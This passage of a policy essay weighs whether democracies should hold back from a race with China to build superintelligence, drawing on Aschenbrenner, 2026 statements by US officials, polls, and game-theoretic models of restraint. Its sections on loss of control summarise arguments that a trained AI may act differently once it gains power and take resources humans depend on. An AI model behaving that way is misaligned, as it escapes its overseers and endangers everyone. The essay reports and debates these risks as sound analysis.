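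The next claim is that China could catch up. In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected China to build power stations and data centres faster than the United States and to steal the best algorithms from poorly guarded American labs. Chinese spies might also steal a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the AI system, which would spare China the work of training its own.

Aschenbrenner thinks a Chinese victory would be worse than an ordinary defeat because it might be permanent. A ruler whose army and police were obedient robots would not have to fear coups and uprisings as past dictators did, and AI systems could check every citizen for signs of dissent. He says this fear doesn't depend on Western values being better. He doubts that anyone knows the right values, and wants to preserve the competition and experiment through which societies correct their mistakes. He also admits that he doesn't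 know what the Chinese leadership intends, and that anyone with such power would be tempted to use it.

Finally, Aschenbrenner wants the democracies to have a "healthy lead" so that they can "cash in" part of it for safety. He expects superhuman systems to be hard to control, and he thinks the leader may have to pause for about six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure it can control them. A country two years ahead could do that and still be 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would probably rush on and accept the danger.

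He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", because a government that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also understand how much it could gain by getting there first. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained little. If both had gone down to zero, a few secret bombs would have been decisive. A treaty against superintelligence would be more like an agreement to go to zero, because the first country to break it and build superintelligence could overpower the rest.

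Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept limits on the spread of the technology, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. The difficulty is that China would have to watch its rival approach total dominance before receiving that offer, and Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives to attack the leader's data centres while an attack could still make a difference.

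In November 2024, five months after the essays appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI its top recommendation. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what this report calls superintelligence. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department would give the industry's supplies its highest priority rating. The commission attached no safety condition to the recommendation and did not suggest using any of the US lead for a delay.

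### American officials in autumn 2026

The argument became central to American politics in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down and on democracies to negotiate with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that their three companies build most of the frontier models with which the United States is racing China.

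President Trump responded the next day, at a golf tournament in Ireland. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that guardrails were possible but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, took the danger more seriously. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", as long as the country kept its edge over China, which he called a national security threat.

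Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who helps run both AI policy and economic relations with China, said in June that the biggest risk from AI was "China getting ahead of us", ranking it above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He went further at an event in early September, saying that if China took a commanding lead in AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). This is premise 5 in its most extreme form, because if nothing else matters, no risk of losing control could justify giving up the lead.

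Trump hardened his position after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. On 26 September he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also ruled out working with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." On 29 September he met the heads of most large American AI companies and then rejected both a slowdown and cooperation with China on safety, according to Gillund's *Trump avviser KI-samarbeid* (2026). KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he said working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies. He did announce a voluntary accord on AI concerns with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

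Bessent's position was more mixed. In an interview published on 3 October he said, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese," but he also said of company heads who wanted regulation that "they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). These remarks are hard to reconcile, because if every leading American lab slowed down, the country would give up some of the lead that he says it cannot lose. He is consistent only if he expects some labs to carry on or thinks the lead is large enough that losing a little would not matter.

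Bessent also said that the United States would lose leverage in its negotiations with China if it lost its lead, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). In November he said that the two governments would use their new dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release, without committing to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

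### Opposition to any slowdown and to a unilateral one

Some of these officials and commentators would object to a slowdown even if China joined it, while others object mainly to slowing down alone.

Trump belongs with the first group. He turned down cooperation on the ground that the United States was ahead. If he feared only that China would cheat or refuse, he would have reason to seek a Chinese promise that inspectors could check. In the terms of the earlier games, he prefers leading alone to joint restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma. He also thinks the danger is a "hoax", a word he used in a phone call with Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Better verification would not change the mind of someone who holds both views, and only evidence that the technology was dangerous might.

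In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, an article for the British magazine UnHerd, Leavy (2026) also rejects the slowdown itself. He argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models, free for anyone to download and modify, on which everyone else builds. He thinks China already leads in open models, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. Amodei's plan would require tests before release and an owner able to withdraw a faulty model, but nobody can withdraw an open model once people have copied it. This is a serious objection to Amodei's plan, but it is weaker against a ban that covers only superintelligence, because a country could honour such a ban and still give away open models below the threshold.

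Johnson is closer to the second group, since he accepts safeguards as long as they do not make the country lose its edge. Aschenbrenner also belongs to that group. He expects the United States to need a pause and wants an eventual agreement with China, but he would not accept a pause that put China ahead.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, supports any company that slows down because its own unreleased models are frightening, and told such companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". But he opposes a coordinated slowdown with common rules, which he suspects Amodei of wanting as a way to hold back newer competitors. One company's restraint does little to weaken the country's position, because its American competitors carry on. For the same reason, it does little to make the world safer, and the company that stops falls behind its competitors.

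### Why a taboo might bind democracies harder

The objection assumes that the taboo would hold in democracies and fail in China, even if both governments endorsed it. The main reason is that citizens of a democracy can enforce a taboo against their own government. Journalists can expose a secret project, judges can order officials to obey a statute, and voters can remove a leader who breaks it. The engineers the project needs can resign or tell the public about it. A Chinese leader who wanted a secret project would control the press and the courts, would face no contested election, and could punish staff who talked.

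Staff at American AI labs can object openly, and some already have. In July 2026, 1,134 of them signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development, according to Stanciuc. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

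Local politics slows the industry as well. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* reports that state lawmakers are introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace. In Pennsylvania, developers seeking state permits must make binding commitments on energy costs and the environment and must win local approval before the state will review their applications. Aschenbrenner complains that such reviews can delay American power projects for a decade, while China has built roughly as much new electricity capacity in the last ten years as the United States has in total.

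So far, though, these pressures have not produced national restraint. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but their president has refused to slow it. Judges have no ban to enforce either, because the United States has no AI-specific safety law. When the White House wanted to block two Anthropic models in June 2026 over their cybersecurity safeguards, it had to use export controls, as Garekar explains. This weakens premise 2 as a prediction about the near future. Democracies might keep a taboo firmly once they had one, but the United States, the most important of them, is far from adopting one.

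Unlike the leader of a democracy, a Chinese leader who came to see superintelligence as a threat to the Communist Party could also stop work on it by decree, with no companies to lobby against him and no court to overrule him. Aschenbrenner says the party might stifle AI with regulation, though he wouldn't count on it.

The asymmetry would do most harm if the democracies had to change their minds quickly. If intelligence agencies found that a rival was close to superintelligence, a government could suspend an ordinary law, but a taboo could be harder to lift. A politician who proposed resuming work might seem as shameless as one who proposed using poison gas, and months could pass before others dared to agree. The resistance to change that makes a taboo reliable in normal times would then be a weakness, though how serious a weakness depends on how far fear of China would move public opinion.

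### Polls on slowing down and on China

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly when pollsters do not mention a rival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. In *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026), Mousicos reports that more than half of voters in another survey opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it.

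None of these polls included the question central to the objection, whether the United States should slow down if China did not. A few came closer, with questions about American leadership, whether rules would slow AI development, or China as a threat. They include Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, and an older poll by America's New Majority Project.

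| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | Extremely or very 43%, somewhat 34%, not too or not at all 22% |
| Associated Press-NORC | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control, and to compete with China? | Extremely or very: human control about 80%, competing with China slightly under half |
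| Gallup | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules? | Keep the rules 80%, develop quickly 9%, unsure 11% |
| America's New Majority Project | After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, do you prefer limits on American AI or developing it as quickly as possible? | Limits 50%, as quickly as possible 33% |

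The New Majority poll is the most informative because it asked people the same question before and after they considered the Chinese threat. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, but half of voters still wanted limits. The question's wording doesn't rule out that some of them would want to drop those limits if China were about to overtake.

When Gallup asked people to choose between rules and speed, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans chose rules. But the question did not mention a rival using the delay to catch up. Pew's question has the opposite problem, because it asks about leading without mentioning any downside. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public seems to regard winning the race as a top national priority. Pew found weaker support, with only 26% of adults under 30 saying that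 American leadership is extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 or over.

Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in AI, while only 12% think the United States is. Trump says the United States is "leading by a lot". Many voters who favour limits may therefore already believe that China is ahead, which would make their support more durable than the objection implies. Or they may not have thought about the two subjects together.

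The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that polls on AI, found that voters overwhelmingly preferred continuing development with guardrails to either halting AI or giving companies free rein, according to Time. In the same survey, 63% thought it should be illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China.

### Between stopping and full speed

The voters' preference points to a gap in the argument. If a rival may carry on, the democracies have a reason not to fall behind it. This does not mean they must move as fast as possible, though many advocates of racing conclude that it does. A country that is well ahead can slow down and still be in front, and one that is pulling away can slow to its rival's pace without losing any of its lead.

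A simple calculation shows how much room there is. Let *L* be the democracies' lead, measured in months of the rival's work, and let *f* be their speed as a multiple of the rival's. After *T* months their lead is

*L* + (*f* − 1)*T*

The table applies this to one year, starting from the long and short leads that Aschenbrenner compares.

| Democracies' speed | Result if they start 24 months ahead | Result if they start 2 months ahead |
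|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the rival's | 30 months ahead | 8 months ahead |
| The same as the rival's | 24 months ahead | 2 months ahead |
| Half the rival's | 18 months ahead | 4 months behind |
| Stopped | 12 months ahead | 10 months behind |

With a two-year lead, the democracies could spend a year at half speed and keep the same 18-month margin that Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would leave. With a two-month lead, they could do no more than match the rival's pace. If the lead is two years, going as fast as possible is right only if extra months of lead are worth more than extra time for safety, and anyone who holds that view has to argue for it rather than just point out that China will not stop.

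Aschenbrenner sees this and plans for it, reasoning that a large lead gives the United States room to slow down, whereas Trump sees a large lead as a reason to refuse to. Bessent's point about leverage has a similar difficulty. If China negotiates because the United States is ahead, the lead is useful in bargaining only if Washington is willing to offer something for China's concessions. An offer to slow down together is an obvious candidate.

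Advocates of speed can reply that nobody knows exactly how large the lead is. Suppose the best estimate is 12 months but could be off by six, and the democracies want to stay at least three months ahead. They can then safely give up only three months. If the estimate could be off by nine months or more, they can safely give up nothing. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive during an intelligence explosion, which would make a mistake more dangerous. A government might then reasonably keep a much larger margin than it expects to need.

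The risk of theft is a reason to guard the labs rather than to work faster. If Chinese spies could copy each new American model within weeks, the United States would be only weeks ahead however fast it worked, and faster progress would give China better models to copy. Security would then protect the lead more than speed would, without taking time away from safety work. Aschenbrenner himself puts securing the labs first among the things the United States must do.

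The middle course works for a slowdown by the democracies, but not for an unconditional taboo. A taboo has no end date, so the democracies' speed towards superintelligence stays at zero while *T* keeps growing. If the rival keeps working at a steady pace, a 24-month lead is gone after two years. To avoid that, either the rival would have to stop too, or the democracies would have to be prepared to resume work when it came too close, which would make their restraint conditional.

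## The case that no state can win a race to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner and Trump both treat superintelligence as a prize that the winner can keep and use. Some critics reply that a race would probably end in war, in a system nobody can control, or in the loss of democracy in the winning country. If these critics are right, the lead a rival would gain from restraint by democracies is not worth having, and premise 5 of the objection fails.

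### The assumptions behind a race

Katzke and Futerman (2024) give the fullest version of this reply in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept for the sake of argument what supporters of a race believe, that superintelligence is coming and would be decisive, and argue that these beliefs make a race unwise.

One of these beliefs is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require the AI's abilities to grow very quickly, because rivals could match or disrupt a slow advance. The AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The other belief is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and put their own survival first. Advocates of racing usually say that the United States must race to avoid being dominated, and a state would have that motive only if it understood the stakes.

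Greater optimism about AI does not easily defeat this kind of argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes a similar point about people who want to win the race but dismiss worries about control. A country that comes second can steal an ordinary technology, like electricity or the stealth bomber, and catch up. If AI is instead so powerful that coming second would be fatal, control matters more than anything else. But the argument works only against people who want to race out of fear. A government that wanted supremacy for its own sake could accept Katzke and Futerman's reasoning about security and still decide that supremacy was worth the risk.

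### War before anyone wins

If a superintelligent system could disable China's nuclear forces, Chinese leaders would see an American project to build one as a threat to their country's survival. They would have to act before it was finished, because afterwards they could not retaliate. Katzke and Futerman think China might try cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the United States would not answer a limited attack with all-out nuclear war. They cite a war game about advanced AI in which the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This suggests that such an attack can look reasonable to someone who is losing, though a war game is weak evidence of what a real government would do.

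Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid this danger and find a problem with each. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might keep its project secret, but the electricity use, the construction and the movements of leading researchers would be hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might hold off attacking because it expected to win, but that would require a very close race.

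Aschenbrenner's plan to build a large lead and use part of it to work on safety has a serious problem, because a large lead gives China a reason to attack and a small one leaves no time for that work. Espionage creates the same difficulty, because China can keep up if its spies succeed and has more reason to attack if they fail. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that the plan depends on an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

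The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a China unaware of the stakes would not be a rival. Chinese companies could approach superintelligence for commercial reasons while leaders in Beijing paid little attention. The United States would then have a rival to beat and little reason to fear an attack. *Triple Risk* gives other reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Officials with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a large project, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But a government might take that risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of it between one in three and even.

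### Loss of control and loss of democracy

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would be militarily decisive, a loss of control is both worse and more likely than it would otherwise be, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. It is worse because a system able to defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. It is more likely because the system would have to improve extremely fast to leave every competitor behind, probably by doing AI research itself. Methods that controlled one version might fail on a much more capable one, and engineers would have little time to invent new ones. A race would shorten that time further and draw researchers away from safety.

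A country might instead pull ahead gradually, which would give its engineers more time. Katzke and Futerman think this is less likely to produce a decisive advantage because rivals would see the result coming and the knowledge would spread across borders. That conclusion is less certain than the rest, because American export controls on chips are meant to preserve such a lead.

Even a system that obeyed its owners could end democracy in the country that built it. The few people in charge of it, whether in a company or a government agency, would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as the country had over its rivals. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but an obedient AI system would carry it out unless its makers had designed it to put the constitution above its instructions. Designing it that way would take time and public debate, and a secret crash programme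 would allow little of either.

Aschenbrenner's fear of a dictator with robot police supports this argument, because an American president with the same police would not need to fear a coup or an uprising either. But this danger weakens the case for racing less than the others do. An American who thought that a Chinese victory would certainly end freedom, while an American victory only might end it, might still prefer to race.

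AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) is a shorter version of the same paper for general readers, so it isn't independent support. It presents the dangers as three barriers that a state would have to pass in turn. The state would need to finish the project without provoking an attack, keep control of the system, and prevent the system's owners from taking over the country. A state with a hypothetical 80% chance of passing each barrier would have only about a 51% chance of passing all three.

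The winner would then have to stay ahead. *Winning arms races* asks supporters of a race what they would do a year or two after reaching human-level AI, when other countries would know it was possible and could copy or steal it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) concludes that the winner would have to stop everyone else from continuing, which could lead to war. Aschenbrenner's answer is the deal he would offer China, but it would work only if China trusted a country that had just become able to break its promises without being punished.

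### Yudkowsky and Soares on who builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whichever country built it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has studied the control of advanced AI for two decades, and Soares is its president.

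AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning. Engineers train a modern AI system with an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system gives good answers, and nobody can read from those numbers what it will do in new circumstances. Training rewards good behaviour, but the drives that produce it may lead the system to act differently once it has more power. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the human taste for sugar, which evolved because it led people to energy-rich food. People later invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste but contains no energy. A superintelligence with similarly misdirected drives would need resources to pursue them and, without any malice, would take the ones humans depend on. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would lose the resulting conflict as surely as any human loses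 to a strong chess program, even though nobody can predict the moves.

None of these steps depends on who owns the data centre. Yudkowsky and Soares call AI development "a race to suicide" in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website. An American who accepts their argument should fear an American superintelligence as much as a Chinese one.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is much more disputed than Katzke and Futerman's, because it relies on claims about the technology rather than on what supporters of a race already believe. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers the case unproven. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call the book the closest thing to a standard statement of the case for AI doom, and reject that case. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, their conclusion holds even if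 superintelligence would give no country a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on that advantage.

### How shared disaster changes the payoffs

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. The table gives their payoffs, then two more sets based on Yudkowsky and Soares's view. The democracies' payoff comes first in each pair. In the last two columns, a payoff of 1 to the democracies means disaster.

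| Democracies | Rival | Katzke and Futerman | Both expect disaster whoever builds it | Only the democracies expect disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 10, 10 | 4, 4 | 4, 3 |
| Race | Hold back | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Hold back | Race | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 4 |
| Race | Race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |

With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state needs very little trust in its rival to hold back. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = 1/9, so a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will. Imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence. Concern about relative gains also matters less, because a government's *k* would have to exceed (10 − 2)/(2 − 0), or 4, to turn this game into a prisoner's dilemma, compared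 with 1/3 in the earlier example.

Those numbers are only illustrative, and another example in the same paper gives a different result. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers being at China's mercy as bad as extinction. Racing then carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back 20%, so a government that cares only about survival will race. With the payoffs in the table, the same government would hold back even if it thought China was 80% likely to race.

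The two examples differ because they assume different amounts of danger. In the table, racing alone scores 2 points out of 10, as though it would usually end badly, while in the other example it has a 90% chance of ending well. People who agree that a race is dangerous can therefore still disagree about whether to join one. In the 90% example, the United States would do better to hold back only if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

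If both sides expect any race to superintelligence to end in certain disaster, they expect the same outcome whether one side races or both do. Each side does better by holding back if the other does, so neither has a reason to cheat on an agreement. A side that holds back while the other races loses nothing, because even winning would end in the same disaster. This removes the fear of being exploited, which Jervis thought drove the security dilemma most strongly. In that situation, the objection that restraint would hand a rival a lasting advantage is false, because the disaster would kill everyone, including the rival.

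### A rival that goes on anyway

A realist can accept all this and still object to the democracies stopping alone. If they hold back and China carries on, their payoff in the middle column is 1, the same as if they had raced. They lose nothing by holding back, but they still face the same disaster.

One country's restraint could still help indirectly, because a rival might slow down if it no longer feared an American victory or had no new American models to copy. But the danger comes from whichever capable developer is least careful, a problem that *Triple Risk* calls the "unilateralist's curse". If five such developers each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five would do so would be only 59%. One country's restraint removes a single developer from that calculation.

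The counterargument is stronger if disaster is likely but not certain. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes a critic who argues that deterrence will not prevent a race unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". A country that holds back and turns out to be wrong about the danger cannot retaliate, because its rival already has a working superintelligence. The threshold depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat, which people disagree about. When physicists discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. During the Cold War, by contrast, people who said "Better dead than Red" considered defeat worse than nuclear war. Officials who feel that way about China might accept a substantial risk of losing control of a superintelligence.

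Dario Amodei takes the danger seriously but draws a different conclusion from Katzke and Futerman. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, he argued, like Aschenbrenner, for a lead large enough that some of it could be given up to work on safety. If the United States and China were level, he said, the United States would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate others. On this view, when a rival will not stop, the most careful developer should try to build superintelligence first. That is a reasonable second-best policy if careful developers have a much better chance of keeping control. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to being careful enough. If they are right, building it first would only bring the disaster sooner.

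### A rival that does not believe in the danger

The last column of the table shows the hardest case for the reply. The democracies expect disaster from any superintelligence, but the rival expects an ordinary victory and sees a prisoner's dilemma. It will therefore race whatever the democracies do, even if they are right and the victory it expects is impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless government might build superintelligence if it thought AI had a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They expect leaders who understood the real danger to hold back, and they point out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. But North Korea did build them, in defiance of international law, because having them was useful. Fear of the consequences can stop a government from using a nuclear weapon it already has. On their account,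 building superintelligence is itself the fatal step, so fear would have to stop governments from building it, before anyone had seen it work.

Belief is also hard to check. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't tell whether a leader is truly afraid, and a government might exaggerate its fears to persuade others to stop. People can also know the arguments well and still reject them, as critics such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu do. The commentator Noah Smith takes the problem of disbelief seriously, writing in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that "we need to make CHINA properly scared". Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, imagines Xi Jinping telling a worried American president to fix his own runaway AI. This is speculation about Xi, but a leader could plausibly take that attitude if he thought the danger lay in American carelessness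 rather than the technology itself.

China could make the same complaint about the United States, whose president has called the danger a "hoax". A Chinese official who fully accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would therefore have good reason to doubt that China could save itself by restraint alone. Roussel and colleagues leave this problem for later work, because in their model both states have the same estimate of how bad a loss of control would be.

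Yudkowsky and Soares would use a treaty backed by force to restrain a government that was not convinced by this argument. In the last column, a penalty of more than 1 would make the rival hold back whatever the democracies did. They cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A strike on Chinese data centres would risk the great-power war that Katzke and Futerman want to avoid, so such enforcement works best against countries much weaker than the treaty's members.

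Governments that believe in the danger therefore have a common interest in stopping together, but the case against racing does not show that one of them should stop alone. In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0, but it would get 1 by racing too. Bauschard (2026), who criticizes the race in *The Race to What?*, doubts that the United States would control an AI powerful enough to dominate the world, but agrees with Amodei that the country "cannot simply stop" while China continues.

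Yudkowsky and Soares also want a joint halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which starts from their book, proposes limiting the size of AI training runs, tracking chips to check compliance, and banning research that leads towards superintelligence. It describes these measures as technically sufficient if governments adopted them now, but concedes that the political will does not yet exist.

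## The case for restraint that depends on what rivals do

A government that holds back can resume work as soon as it finds out that its rival has cheated, and then both sides are racing. Trusting the wrong rival therefore sets it back by the time it takes to notice the cheating and restart.

If American intelligence needed three months to discover a secret Chinese project and American labs needed two more to restart, the democracies would lose five months. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A five-month loss would cut a six-month lead to one month and a twelve-month lead to seven. A country only four months ahead would end up a month behind, so the objection that restraint hands rivals the lead would still apply. Better inspection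 shortens the time to discovery, and keeping staff and data centres ready shortens the restart.

### Tit for tat and what it needs

The best-known study of such policies is by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Around 1980 he invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other for 200 rounds. The simplest of the 14 entries, Anatol Rapoport's "tit for tat", won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its opponent did in the previous round. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries, submitted by people who knew the results of the first.

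Tit for tat never scores more than the opponent it is playing. It won because it did well with many different partners and because no opponent could exploit it for more than one round at a time. It therefore suits a government that mainly fears falling behind better than one that wants to come out ahead.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod explains that the strategy works only if the players expect to meet again and don't know which round will be the last, because nobody could punish cheating in a known last round. Each player must also be able to see what the other did, and care enough about later rounds for the threat of punishment to matter.

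If we treat the ranks in the earlier prisoner's dilemma as amounts, we can calculate how much players must care about later rounds for holding back to be the better choice. Let *w* be the value of each round as a fraction of the value of the round before. Against a rival playing tit for tat, a player who always holds back gets 3 every round, worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. Against the same rival, a player who always races gets 4 in the first round and 2 in every later round, worth 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Holding back is better when *w* is above ½.

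If two players use tit for tat and one wrongly believes that the other has cheated, they can get stuck in a cycle of retaliation. An American analyst who mistook a weather-forecasting centre for a secret training site could start such a cycle. A more forgiving version of the strategy, which overlooks some apparent defections, does better when players make mistakes, but it is dangerous if a defection is real and large.

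### A race that may be decided in one round

Miller noted that tit for tat would fail if one successful defection brought a decisive strategic advantage, because the winner could refuse to play another round.

The calculation can include this danger. Suppose racing alone for one round has a chance *q* of winning outright, after which the winner gets 4 in every later round. Holding back is now better only if

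*q* < 1 − 1/(2*w*)

With a *w* of 0.9, the limit is about 44%. It never rises above 50%, even for a government that values the future almost as much as the present. If one round of cheating is more likely than not to win the race, no threat of later punishment will deter it in this game, and the players are effectively making a single choice.

However, the length of a round depends on how often each side can check the other. Suppose a year of undetected cheating would bring a 60% chance of winning outright, but a month would bring only 5%. Annual inspections would then fail whatever the value of *w*, while monthly inspections would work if *w* from one month to the next was above about 0.53. This is why it helps to divide restraint into small steps, as Jervis recommended.

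Faster AI progress makes conditional restraint harder. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond predicts that once AI fully automates AI research, an improvement that now takes three to six months could arrive every 24 hours. At that speed, monthly inspections would miss years of progress at today's pace. Conditional restraint therefore has a much better chance of working if it begins before that point and limits the use of AI to build better AI.

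### Starting from a race already under way

Under tit for tat, each player copies the other's last move, so once both have raced in the same round, they will race forever. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out, which he called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension Reduction, or GRIT.

One side publicly announces a small concession, invites its rival to reciprocate without demanding it, and carries out the concession on schedule. It chooses concessions that the rival can check and that leave its own defences intact, and it makes several even if the rival doesn't reciprocate at first. If the rival responds, the next steps are larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side resists firmly but proportionately and leaves the offer open. President Kennedy tried something similar in 1963.

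GRIT begins with unilateral restraint, but the first step risks little and the later steps depend on the rival. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a much bolder first step for AI. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume "as slowly as possible without losing". Osgood would probably have wanted a smaller first step, because a full pause reduces the US lead while the talks go on.

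The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied which concessions create trust, notably in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A trivial concession isn't evidence of good faith, because a government planning to cheat would make it too. If a concession gives up too much, even an honest government will be unwilling to make it. Concessions build trust when they are large enough that a state that wants to dominate would refuse to make them, but small enough that a state that wants only security would agree.

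Suppose a government that wants only security loses 1 unit from a six-month delay, while one that hopes to win the race loses 3 because the months are worth more to it. If either would gain 2 from being trusted, only the first will accept the delay, so its rival can infer that it wants only security. If both governments lost less than 2 from the delay, both would accept it and the rival would learn nothing. This example makes Glaser's argument that restraint can reveal a state's motives more exact.

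Another way to start is a pledge that takes effect only when enough others have joined. Nobody has to stop first, so signing carries little risk, but those who refuse to join can keep the pledge from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, and some of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A pledge on superintelligence could name fewer countries because fewer can build it, but it would do little without those two.

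### Amodei's essays of 2026

Amodei's views on slowing down changed during 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he thought stopping AI was unrealistic but a slight slowdown was possible if export controls on chips first held the autocracies back. In a June essay, he wrote that export controls, transparency laws and collecting data on jobs were not enough.

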